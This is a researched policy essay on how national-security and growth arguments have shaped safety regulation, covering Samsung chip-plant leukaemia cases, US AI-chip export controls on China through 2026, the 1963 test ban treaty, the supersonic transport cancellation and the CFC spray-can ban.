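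Meanwhile, chip production was growing in Asia. A 2017 South Korean study, *The relationship between spontaneous abortion and female workers in the semiconductor industry*, found no significant overall difference in miscarriages between factory and clerical workers. But among women who became pregnant before 2008, those who packaged finished chips had about twice the odds of miscarriage of clerical workers. Kim, Kim and Lim (2015), in *Reproductive Hazards Still Persist in the Microelectronics Industry*, used national insurance claims from 2008 to 2012 and found a higher risk of miscarriage. These records avoid relying on anyone's memory but lack information about which chemicals each woman handled.

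### Samsung and the secret workplace reports

In 2003, at 18, Hwang Yu-mi started work at Samsung's Giheung chip plant, south of Seoul, where she dipped wafers in chemicals. Doctors diagnosed her with leukaemia in 2005, and she died in March 2007. The woman who had worked beside her had died of leukaemia the year before. Hwang's father, Hwang Sang-ki, a taxi driver, applied for workers' compensation and later said that Samsung had offered him money to drop the matter. He helped found Banolim, known in English as SHARPS, a group that collected dozens of similar cases.

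The state compensation agency rejected the family's claim in 2009. A government study had not found a statistically significant excess of leukaemia among chip workers, and nobody could say exactly what Hwang Yu-mi had breathed. In 2011 a Seoul court ruled that her work had probably caused or at least hastened the illness, and an appeals court agreed in 2014. The courts accepted the claims of two of the five families who had sued together; the other three could not show enough exposure.

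Leukaemia is rare, so one plant produces few cases whether or not it is dangerous. In 2019 the government's safety agency published a ten-year study of about 200,000 workers at six chip companies. Women in the industry were 1.19 times as likely as the general population to develop leukaemia and 1.71 times as likely to die of it. They were 1.55 times as likely as other employed women to develop it and 2.3 times as likely to die of it. This second comparison is fairer because people with jobs tend to be healthier than people without them. The agency concluded that the working environment had probably contributed.

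Samsung apologised in 2014. It rejected a mediator's proposal for an independent foundation to run compensation, and set up its own scheme in 2015. Banolim's supporters camped outside its Seoul offices for almost three years. In November 2018 Samsung accepted binding mediation, apologised again, and agreed to pay up to 150 million won (about $130,000) per worker without requiring proof that the plant had caused the illness.

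The security argument arose from a dispute over evidence. South Korean employers must regularly measure the chemicals in their workplaces and report the results to the labour ministry. Families wanted those reports as evidence for their claims. In February 2018 an appeals court ordered the ministry to release the reports for one Samsung plant to the family of a worker who had died of leukaemia. The ministry then decided to release others.

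Samsung went to court and to an administrative appeals body to stop this. It also asked the trade ministry whether the reports contained *national core technology*, a legal category for technology whose leak abroad could seriously harm the country's security and economy. The company argued that a rival, presumably a Chinese one, could use the names and locations of the processes to work out how Samsung arranged a production line. In April 2018 the trade ministry's experts agreed that parts of the reports qualified. The appeals body suspended the release, and in 2019 a court in Suwon ruled that Samsung could keep the names of processes and work areas secret.

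That August the National Assembly went further and amended the law on industrial technology, with no votes against. Japan had restricted exports of three chip-making chemicals to South Korea the month before, and legislators were thinking about protecting the industry. Public bodies could now disclose information about national core technology only if doing so posed no risk to security or the economy. The law also barred people who had obtained such information legally from using it for another purpose. Banolim objected that a sick worker's lawyer could now break the law by sharing an exposure report with a journalist or another family.

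Samsung's concern about competitors was plausible, because a detailed plan of a production line has commercial value. But the families most needed the names of the chemicals and the amounts in the air. The government could have released those without the layout, or let doctors and claimants read the full reports in confidence. Instead, Samsung had to persuade a panel of experts chosen by a ministry that promotes industry. The families could not check the panel's reasoning, and Samsung did not have to show publicly that a rival could learn anything important from the measurements.

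The security argument succeeded in the dispute over disclosure but did not stop the compensation. In 2017, in a case about a worker at a Samsung display factory, South Korea's Supreme Court had ruled that when an employer withholds information or the state investigates badly, judges should count the missing evidence in the worker's favour. This protects trade secrets while making the employer bear part of the burden of secrecy. It helps people who are already ill but does much less for workers who want to know what they are breathing now.

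### Environmental exemptions for chip plants

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to subsidise American chip factories. Its sponsors argued, much as the Defense Science Board had in 1987, that the country should not depend on foreign suppliers, though by then their main concern was Taiwan. Federally funded projects normally fall under the National Environmental Policy Act, which environmentalists had used against the nuclear licence at Calvert Cliffs. Companies and legislators from both parties warned that the environmental reviews required by the Act could delay plants the government had just declared urgent.

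On 2 October 2024 President Biden signed the Building Chips in America Act, which exempted a subsidised plant from the review if it met any one of three conditions:

- construction began before the end of 2024
- the federal support consisted only of loans or loan guarantees
- the subsidy came to less than 10% of the project's cost.

Supporters could point out that full environmental impact statements under the law had taken four and a half years on average across the federal government. But most chip plants on existing industrial land would have needed a shorter assessment, and the largest projects were already under way. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had started building in Arizona in 2021. Supporters answered that companies might have to stop work while officials finished their reviews. Congress acted before anyone could test this prediction.

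The exempted plants still need permits under state law and federal clean air and water laws. The exemption removed the requirement to study a project's overall effects, including its water use, and to let the public comment on them. That is a real loss in a dry state such as Arizona. The growth and security arguments prevailed with bipartisan support despite modest evidence, partly because nobody could yet identify anyone who had been harmed.

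A more technical dispute concerns PFAS, thousands of fluorinated chemicals that break down extremely slowly. Researchers have linked some of them to cancer and other illnesses. Chip-makers use PFAS in light-sensitive coatings, etching gases, and the pipes and seals of their plants. In 2023 five European countries proposed restricting about 10,000 of these chemicals across the European Union, but delaying the restrictions on chip-making by more than a decade. The SIA replied that replacing some of them could take even longer, and that nobody knew of a replacement for certain uses. In 2024 Maine's legislature exempted semiconductors and the materials used to make them from the state's ban on products containing PFAS.

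Much of the industry's case is an objection to the design of the rules, since more time would satisfy it, and replacing the chemicals is difficult. Past experience partly supports both sides. IBM removed PFOS and PFOA, two of the most notorious PFAS, from its chip-making by 2010, so companies can replace particular chemicals when they have to. But the industry often replaced them with other PFAS. Regulators could also let plants keep using the chemicals indoors while limiting what they discharge, which would protect people who drink from nearby rivers. A complete exemption would not require those limits.

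### What the export controls measured

Export controls on chips are security rules, so companies that oppose them cannot simply tell the government to put security first. In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and it expected to refuse most applications. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the policy to officials and researchers who thought that AI might soon match the general abilities of humans, and that the first country to build such AI would gain a lasting advantage.

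They chose chips because China could not easily get them elsewhere. Nvidia, a Californian company, designed most of the world's advanced AI chips, and TSMC made them in Taiwan. Foreign availability had weakened encryption controls in the 1990s, but it was very low for AI chips.

To identify powerful chips, the rule gave each chip a score, calculated by multiplying the number of operations it could perform per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score was 312 × 16 = 4,992. A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

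| Nvidia chip | Score | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Allowed until April 2025, and again from that summer |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Restricted until January 2026, then licensed case by case |

Nvidia designed the A800 for China by slowing down the A100's connections and changing nothing else. In October 2023 the Commerce Department blocked this workaround by dropping connection speed as a test. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored just under 2,400, one of the new rule's lower limits. The H20 also had fast memory, which made it better at running trained AI models than its score suggests. These redesigns were legal, and they show that a firm can keep most of its market under a rule with a fixed threshold, and that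 officials then have to keep moving it.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the *AI diffusion rule*, which extended chip export licensing to most of the world. About 18 close allies could buy chips freely, while most other countries faced limits on the number they could import. The rule also covered the files that contain a trained AI model. Nvidia called the rule "misguided" and, according to Transformer, argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world".

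The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, amid protests from industry and allied governments, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Critics could show that the rule was complicated and had offended friendly countries, but their claim that restricted buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers was weak at the time. In June 2025, a senior Commerce official told Congress that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, too few even for Chinese customers. The official was defending the controls, but no public evidence suggested that Huawei had many chips to spare.

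### Dependence or capacity?

The administration changed its mind about the H20 within three months. In April 2025 it required a licence for the chip, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in unsold stock and commitments. In July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met President Trump, the administration said it would grant the licences. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Nvidia later agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from these sales.

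Lutnick's explanation is the main argument for selling. Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips also write programs for Nvidia's software, which makes it expensive for them to switch. Their money funds Nvidia's research rather than Huawei's. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, defined winning as the world running on American technology. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), Huang's written evidence to the Senate, likewise puts first the principle that the world's AI should run on American-built infrastructure.

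Opponents of chip sales to China argue that computing power is what Chinese developers lack most, and that every chip sold helps fill the gap. Dmitri Alperovitch, who runs a Washington think tank, told a House committee in April 2026 that supplying China with the best chips was "the modern equivalent of selling rockets to the Soviets", according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026). Chinese executives have given this view some support. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was.

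Both camps fear the same loss, which simplifies the break-even calculation. Suppose that a control lowers the chance of losing the lead by p, because China gets less computing power, but raises it by q, because China builds its own industry sooner. With L as the loss and C as the cost to American companies, the control is worth keeping if

pL > C + qL, or p − q > C/L.

If L is as large as both sides say, C/L is close to zero, and the control is worth keeping whenever p is larger than q. The claim that America must win the race supports neither side, because they disagree about which policy makes winning more likely.

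Huang's second principle in his Senate statement, that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country, is in tension with unrestricted sales. If the number of chips matters, selling them to a rival narrows the gap. The dependence argument therefore works best for chips that are good enough to keep Chinese customers from switching but too weak to help them much. The H20 was arguably in that range. The H200 scores almost seven times as high as the H20 and more than three times the 2022 limit, so the argument is much harder to make for it.

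Trump nevertheless agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200 after a 2025 summit with President Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang. In January 2026, the government began reviewing license applications case by case. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, says that Washington approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and imposed a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States. The tariff raises money but does not make the chips less useful to a Chinese laboratory. The revenue would not have compensated for any danger the sales posed, and if they posed none, the government had no security reason to restrict them.

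The Chinese government then became the main obstacle by limiting imports of the H200. It wanted to reduce its reliance on American technology, even though Chinese companies were short of computing power. By November 2026, about 600,000 of the chips were sitting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. This is the best evidence so far against the dependence argument, because a seller cannot keep a customer dependent if the customer's government refuses to allow it.

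Beijing might have been less determined to develop its own chips if Washington had never restricted sales. *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (Global Times, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who say that American pressure could speed up the shift to domestic chips. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state, which would like the controls removed. China had also been subsidising its chip industry for years before the US controls of 2022, so they may have accelerated the policy but did not create it.

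Dependence is also useful only if the United States can threaten to cut off supply. Chips already in China keep working for years after Washington bans further deliveries. Renting Chinese companies time on chips in another country would be a better way to create dependence, because the owner can cut off access in a day.

Nvidia's accounts allow a partial check on what the controls cost. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first licensed H200 shipments made up less than 1% of the company's $89 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter that ended in July 2026. For the next quarter, Nvidia forecast sales of $108 billion while assuming no data-centre computing revenue from China. It then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there, about 2% of the forecast. So Nvidia did not need China to grow, which undermines the claim that Chinese sales pay for American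 research. Nvidia could have sold far more there in an open market, and the figures don't measure those lost sales. But Huang has said that constraints were holding back the company's growth. If Nvidia was short of production capacity, other customers would have bought at least some of the chips that China did not.

### The return of stricter controls

By 2026 Chinese companies were getting access to restricted chips in two other ways. Smugglers moved them through intermediaries, and in March the Justice Department announced a case involving $2.5 billion of chips. Other companies stayed within the law by renting computing time in data centres outside China, especially in Southeast Asia.

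On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, announced a rule requiring exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The law firm Morrison Foerster says qualifying American-owned customers are excluded. Exporters also need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide computing power above a set limit to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit is a combined score of 12 million, or about 760 H200 chips. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

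The agency's statement endorsed both sides of the old argument, promising to promote "the global adoption of American technology" while keeping sensitive technology from threatening national security, according to *US moves to block China’s remote access to AI chips* (2026). The agency's rule formally abolished most of the diffusion rule but brought back licensing for five countries that the diffusion rule had also covered. It applies to renting chips as well as buying them, so it limits foreign dependence on rented chips, which the United States could cut off more easily than purchased ones.

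The rule also took effect before anyone outside the government could comment on it. Johnson (2026) explains in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the department relied on a 2018 export control law to skip the usual notice. Companies may send comments until January 2027, but they have to comply in the meantime. Unlike in the 2018 dispute over foreign investment, the security argument shortened the procedure, as securitisation theory predicts.

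The timing makes it hard to say how much the arguments mattered. Huang had resigned on 12 November after reports of extramarital affairs, one of them allegedly with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips. American officials reportedly suspect the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, and China denies the allegations. The Justice Department says it has no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Lawyers had expected parts of the rule, so the scandal probably affected its timing and severity more than whether it was issued.

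Nvidia soon changed its position. On 17 November its interim chief executive said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips to China, but did not explain why. *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, said "national security dynamics" were changing the company's market. The board created a committee to oversee export controls. On 23 November it reinstated Huang after hearing from senior government officials. In *Jensen Huang is back for Nvidia—and for US national security*, Tatlow (2026) suggests that his return required closer ties between the company and the state.

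Trump had pressed for Huang's return. Trump owns between $11 million and $55 million of Nvidia stock, according to a Reuters review cited in China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (2026). Senator Chuck Schumer accused him of putting his own finances ahead of national security. The White House says outside institutions manage the president's investments independently.

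When Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, he faced the same problem as companies in the investment dispute. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, telling him that "Profit will never come before patriotism", and the senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accusing him of boosting profits at the expense of security. In his written statement, Huang avoided the growth argument almost entirely. He gave no figure for lost sales or jobs, and wrote that "America's national security comes first."

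Jensen Huang still argued that American companies should be free to sell older chips abroad if the government allows it. Republican Senator Katie Britt called this "totally unacceptable" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Huang admitted that smugglers were getting systems with Nvidia's chips into China, but said he did not believe Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it suspected of diverting them.

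For now, the argument about capacity has won. Its supporters can point to smuggling as evidence of strong Chinese demand for the chips, but they cannot show how much the controls have slowed Chinese AI. The controls were almost four years old when Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months. That small lead might mean that the controls had failed, that smuggling and renting had weakened them, or that China would have caught up without them.

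Better records of where the chips go would help decide between these explanations. Nvidia has developed software to check a chip's identity and location, but Huang told the senators that some customers and countries may not accept it. Members of both parties want Congress to pass the Chip Security Act, which is meant to stop buyers from redirecting legally exported chips to China. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027. MLex's *US scrutiny of Nvidia AI chip exports to continue despite Huang's resignation* reports that they are already investigating Nvidia's sales to China and the administration's decision to license them.

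## When has safety won against both arguments?

In 1963 the United States agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the open air. In 1971 it cancelled its supersonic airliner, and in 1987 it signed a treaty to cut production of chemicals that destroy ozone. Opponents warned that the test ban would help the Soviet Union build better weapons, that cancelling the airliner would reduce jobs and exports, and that American limits on the chemicals would mostly help European producers.

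### Fallout and the case for testing

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain set off 231 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified documents. The Atomic Energy Commission denied that the American tests harmed anyone's health. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, and senior Pentagon officials also argued that the country had to keep testing to stay ahead of the Soviet Union.

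The security argument had force because designers could not be sure that a new type of bomb would work until they exploded one. The claim about health was weaker, and the 1954 Bravo test in the Pacific made it very hard to defend. The bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons, almost double what its designers had expected, and spread dangerous radiation over about 5,000 square miles. *Fallout*, the radioactive dust that drifts down after an explosion, reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. One of them died, and Burr and Montford say that radiation certainly played a role.

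Scientists also worried about strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body treats like calcium. It falls on grass, cows eat the grass, and children who drink the milk store the strontium in their bones and teeth. In December 1958 scientists and volunteers in St Louis began collecting baby teeth to measure it. The Public Health Service paid for a laboratory, and the volunteers catalogued tens of thousands of teeth a year, according to the Missouri Encyclopedia. The first results, published in *Science* in November 1961, showed that strontium-90 had risen steadily in children born during the 1950s. Eric Reiss, a physician at Washington University in St Louis, presented the survey's results to the Senate in 1963.

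The survey's best-known finding, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* repeats, is that children born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950. WordDisk's *Baby Tooth Survey* says the findings helped persuade President Kennedy to sign the test ban, but he and the Senate could have seen only the earlier, smaller increases, because children born in 1963 would not start losing baby teeth until about 1969. The teeth proved that fallout was reaching children, but they measured exposure rather than illness, so they did not show how many children it would harm.

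### The moratorium and the inspection dispute

President Eisenhower wanted to stop nuclear testing partly because of how it made the country look. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his National Security Council in May 1954. Four years later his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, asked whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States".

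Eisenhower's scientific advisers also gave him a security argument for stopping nuclear tests. In March 1958 a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe reported that the United States should be ahead of the Soviet Union in nearly every weight class of nuclear weapon by the end of the year, and would keep its lead if both countries then stopped testing. Strauss believed that a ban would raise the chance of losing the lead (a positive q in the break-even calculation), while Bethe's panel thought it would probably lower that chance.

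The Soviet Union announced a halt that month. After a last round of tests in the autumn, all three countries stopped and began negotiating a permanent ban. The moratorium lasted until 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin. The two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

The negotiations stalled over underground tests, which can look like small earthquakes on a seismometer. American officials wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, regarded inspectors as spies. By early 1963 the Soviet Union had offered two or three visits a year, while Kennedy was willing to consider five or six.

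Secrecy made this disagreement worse. In late 1958 an American Air Force office greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes the Soviet Union had. More earthquakes meant more places to hide a test, so the error made a ban look much harder to enforce. Soviet negotiators correctly challenged the numbers, but the Air Force's work was so classified that several years passed before anyone found the mistake.

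Tests in the air did not raise this problem. The radioactive debris that made them dangerous also made them easy to detect, because it drifted across borders and other countries could collect it. In January 1959 John McCone, who succeeded Strauss as chairman of the AEC, suggested that the two sides ban only atmospheric tests for the time being, as a way to continue testing underground. Eisenhower offered roughly this in April, and Khrushchev refused. Khrushchev changed his mind on 2 July 1963, according to the Arms Control Association, and the negotiators in Moscow finished the treaty on 25 July. It was close to McCone's proposal, banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

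### What the military got in return

In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, had argued that the country could maintain its superiority "only through an energetic test program in all environments". If they had repeated this to the Senate, the treaty would probably have failed.

In August the Joint Chiefs supported the treaty instead, and their secret *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12* explains why. They still thought the treaty had military disadvantages. The Soviet Union was ahead in very large bombs, and the Americans could not catch up without atmospheric tests. The Soviet Union could use underground tests to catch up in small battlefield weapons, where the Americans were probably ahead. But the chiefs had never regarded the largest bombs as important, and they thought the treaty might divide the Soviet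 Union from China and slow the spread of nuclear weapons. They thought these gains would offset the technical losses, and they did not mention fallout.

The chiefs also wanted four safeguards:

- a "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" programme of underground tests
- modern weapons laboratories that could keep their scientists
- readiness to resume atmospheric testing quickly
- better equipment for detecting Soviet violations.

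FAS's *Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963), a newsletter from a scientists' group that supported the treaty, describes the Senate hearings in detail. Edward Teller, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb, made the most alarming case against the treaty. He imagined the Soviet Union secretly building a missile defence, leaving the treaty in a day and spending a week on 100 or more test explosions. If the defence worked, he said, "they will have won the world." Other scientists replied that the hard parts of missile defence were mostly radar and computing, which did not require nuclear explosions. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, argued that the treaty would slow Soviet progress and so prolong the American lead.

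A Senate subcommittee voted six to one (NZPA-Reuter, *Senate Begins Debate*) to approve a report that found "serious, perhaps even formidable" disadvantages in the treaty. To reassure doubtful senators, Kennedy publicly repeated the military safeguards, promising in his *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* (1963) that underground testing would be "vigorously and diligently carried forward". On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

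He and his successors kept the promise. MacDonald (2013) notes in *The Partial Test Ban Treaty* that the United States and the Soviet Union carried out hundreds of underground tests over the following decades. The treaty therefore ended most fallout but did little to limit the development of new weapons. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980. The treaty had no penalty for countries that stayed out.

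### Did fallout decide it?

In his televised *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), Kennedy gave four reasons for the treaty. The first was reducing tension with the Soviet Union, and the second was fallout. He conceded that the number of children with cancer might look small beside natural hazards, but said that "it is not a statistical issue". This was a sensible argument when nobody had a reliable number. In 2001 an American government study tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

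Easing relations between the superpowers explain the timing of the 1963 test ban better than fallout does. Fallout had alarmed the public since 1954, so it cannot explain why Khrushchev accepted in 1963 the kind of ban he had refused in 1959. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments, and Khrushchev called Kennedy's conciliatory speech of June 1963 the best by any president since Roosevelt. Kennedy also hoped that a ban would put pressure on China, which was about to test its first bomb.

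But détente alone does not explain why governments had spent five years negotiating about tests instead of starting with troop numbers or missiles. Burr and Montford trace that to public anxiety about fallout, which had made testing damaging to American diplomacy. Years of campaigning also gave the treaty the wide public approval that helped it through the Senate. This anxiety put a test ban on the agenda, and the military then agreed to one that restricted it little. The chiefs might well have opposed a complete ban to the end. In June 1963 they had found such a ban incompatible with national security unless it allowed small tests and adequate inspections, according to the *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963).

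### An airliner to beat Concorde

In June 1963 the airline Pan Am reserved several Concordes, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France were developing. The next day President Kennedy announced that the United States would build a supersonic transport (SST). *Advice and Dissent* (2019) lists the SST's first supporters as the aircraft industry, the federal aviation agencies and the Air Force. They feared that European or Soviet control of the market would damage American prestige, the trade balance and one of the country's strongest industries.

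The American SST was meant to be bigger and faster than Concorde, carrying nearly 300 passengers at 1,800 miles an hour. No company would pay for it alone, so the US government agreed to cover 90% of the development costs. Boeing won the contract in 1966 with a wing that changed shape in flight, but could not make it work and switched to a fixed wing in 1968. The Soviet Union was the first country to fly a supersonic airliner, the Tu-144.

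Bell (1974), in *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971*, followed the dispute through the debates and later wrote to nearly 400 members of Congress to ask why they voted as they did. The supersonic transport programme had little trouble for most of the 1960s. By early 1971, when Congress had to decide whether to continue it, supporters could point to an employment crisis. Boeing's workforce in Seattle had fallen from 101,000 in 1968 to 55,000, and unemployment there was more than double the national rate. Unions and manufacturers bought full-page newspaper advertisements with a picture of the Soviet Tu-144, which they called "the best that rubles could buy", and promised 150,000 American jobs. Other supporters promised up to 400,000. John Connally, the Treasury Secretary, said the aircraft could improve the trade balance by $22 billion over 20 years.

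Economists disputed these forecasts. Wassily Leontief of Harvard estimated that the programme would create fewer than 3,000 jobs in the near future, and that 200,000 would take 10 to 15 years. Seattle had lost jobs because airlines were not buying Boeing's existing aircraft, and the SST could not quickly end that slump. The trade forecast counted foreign orders for the aircraft but left out the money Americans would spend abroad once they could get there faster. Paul Volcker, a senior Treasury official, had written in May 1970 that an American SST would probably worsen the balance of payments unless foreign competitors soon produced a viable aircraft.

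### Sonic booms and skin cancer

The earliest objection to the SST was the *sonic boom*, the shock wave that hits the ground all along the path of an aircraft flying faster than sound. The booms were loud enough to break windows, and no design could remove them. People who lived near airports also expected the engines to be much louder than those of ordinary jets.

A newer worry was the SST's effect on *ozone*, a form of oxygen high in the atmosphere that absorbs ultraviolet light. The plane would fly in the stratosphere, where the air mixes slowly and exhaust can stay for years. In March 1971 the physicist James McDonald told a House committee that a large fleet could thin the ozone enough to cause 10,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. William Kellogg, an atmospheric scientist who supported the programme, replied that the expected loss of ozone was about what a traveller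 experiences by going from Washington to Boulder, Colorado, which is a mile higher. He suggested describing the extra cancers as one case for every 20,000 people, which in a population of about 205 million is the same risk McDonald had described.

Neither could be sure that it was real, because nobody had measured the stratosphere well enough. The chemist Harold Johnston made the most frightening estimate, calculating that 500 aircraft could destroy half the ozone within a year. Bell takes the estimate from a newspaper report of 30 May 1971, two months after the decisive votes, so it probably influenced them less than later accounts suggest.

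In his *Statement About House Approval of Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program*, President Nixon had promised not to put the aircraft into production "until all environmental concerns have been thoroughly satisfied". His officials argued that Congress was only voting on two prototypes, which could not harm the atmosphere and would help scientists study the risk. This was reasonable as a defense of the prototypes, but it undercut the economic case, because supporters were counting the jobs and exports from a whole fleet while leaving out its pollution. The government expected to recover its money only after Boeing had sold 300 aircraft, and to make a profit of $1 billion after 500.

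Some legislators made a better argument about foreign competition. Senator James McClure reasoned that if Europeans were going to build supersonic airliners anyway, an American one would at least come from a country that cared about the environmental problems. But an American airliner would have added to the number of supersonic flights unless airlines bought it instead of Concorde.

### Why opponents only had to stop the money

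The votes show how quickly support collapsed:

| Date | Chamber | Vote | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1969 | Senate | 22–58 | Rejected an attempt to remove all the money |
| May 1970 | House | 176–162 | Blocked a direct vote on removing it |
| 3 December 1970 | Senate | 52–41 | Removed all $290 million |
| 16 December 1970 | House | 205–185 | Blocked an attempt to reject a $210 million compromise |
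| 18 March 1971 | House | 217–203 | Removed all the money |
| 24 March 1971 | Senate | 46–51 | Refused to restore it |
| May 1971 | Senate | 58–37 | Rejected a House attempt to revive the programme |

To pass a safety law, supporters normally have to win both chambers of Congress and avoid a presidential veto. If either chamber does nothing, the technology goes ahead. The supersonic transport (SST) programme was in the opposite position, because it needed new public money each year and would stop without it. Either chamber could block the money, and Nixon could not restore it with a veto.

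Banning supersonic flight was much harder than refusing to fund a supersonic plane. In 1963 Representative Roman Pucinski, whose district lay near Chicago's main airport, introduced a bill to ban supersonic flight over the United States, but it died in committee. To pass a ban, legislators would have had to decide that the danger was serious enough to forbid a product. In 1971 they only had to decide that the plane was not worth the taxpayers' money, and a plausible doubt was enough for that. Senator William Spong told Bell that he had resolved to side with the environmentalists if the evidence was inconclusive.

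Even so, control over the money did not guarantee victory. After the Senate voted against the SST in December 1970, negotiators from the two chambers restored $210 million by keeping it in the budget for the whole Department of Transportation. Opponents filibustered the bill until party leaders agreed to fund the SST only until the end of March and then hold a separate vote. By then, the House had also adopted a procedure that put each member's vote on an amendment on the public record, so members could no longer quietly vote for the aircraft while telling environmentalists that they opposed it.

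After the Senate's vote on 24 March, NZPA-Reuter reported that the chances of finding enough private money were slim. This makes the case hard to copy, because opponents can't stop a product by cutting government funding if private investors are willing to pay for it.

### Was the SST just a bad investment?

The aircraft had poor commercial prospects. Concorde burned more than six times as much fuel per passenger-mile as Boeing's new 747, and the American SST also depended on technology that did not yet exist. The economist Paul Samuelson advised senators to stop. He argued that the $800 million already "thrown down the drain" was no reason to continue, because the same reasoning would favor continuing even more strongly after they had spent $1.8 billion.

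The replies Bell received support this explanation up to a point. Most of the members who switched from supporting the SST to opposing it cited its cost or the need for other kinds of transport, and many still liked the idea of supersonic travel. Only a minority cited the environment. The members were recalling their decisions three or four years later, the replies came only from those who chose to respond, and politicians may prefer to remember their decisions as prudent. But the pattern is strong enough to rule out environmental concern as the only cause of the SST's defeat.

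Weak economics cannot be the whole explanation either. A government committee expressed serious doubts about the programme's economics in 1969, but the Senate supported it that December by 58 votes to 22. A year later, 52 senators voted against it. Between the two votes, millions of Americans had taken part in the first Earth Day, many members of Congress had faced an election, and the annual funding request had tripled from $96 million to $290 million. Bell concludes that neither the economic nor the environmental objections would have been enough alone. The close votes in March 1971 support this conclusion, since the amendment to remove the money would have failed on a tie if seven members of the House had switched sides, and three senators could have restored the money by switching theirs.

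The programme's early stage also mattered. American Heritage's *Why America Has No Concorde* suggests that the arguments about trade and technological leadership might have prevailed if the government had already spent more money and created more jobs. Several members told Bell that they had switched to supporting the SST because so much of the money had already been spent. The unions that challenged the Detroit reactor in the 1950s had feared that money already spent would sway the AEC in the same way.

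Congress stopped paying for the SST but did not regulate supersonic flight. Concorde entered service in 1976, and no rule limited what it released into the stratosphere. The Federal Aviation Administration did ban civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, which dealt with most of the sonic booms. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to repeal that ban, arguing that it had weakened American competitiveness.

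### Spray cans and foreign producers

The SST dispute had made ozone a political subject, and in 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland identified chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a much more common threat to it. These gases were used in most spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners. CFCs are so stable that they reach the stratosphere intact, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Molina and Rowland warned that a 10% loss of ozone could cause up to 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States.

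The chemical company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, according to the Rapid Transition Alliance. At first it mostly disputed the science. *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by campaigners, cites a trade magazine that quoted the company's chairman in 1975 calling the theory "a science fiction tale". DuPont also promised to stop making CFCs if the evidence against them became convincing.

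In March 1978, three federal agencies announced a ban on CFCs in most spray cans, with exemptions for products such as medical inhalers (Singer 2023, *Chlorofluorocarbons Are Banned in the United States*). The growth argument was weak because manufacturers could switch to other gases or to hand pumps, which were often cheaper. Many customers had already stopped buying CFC sprays.

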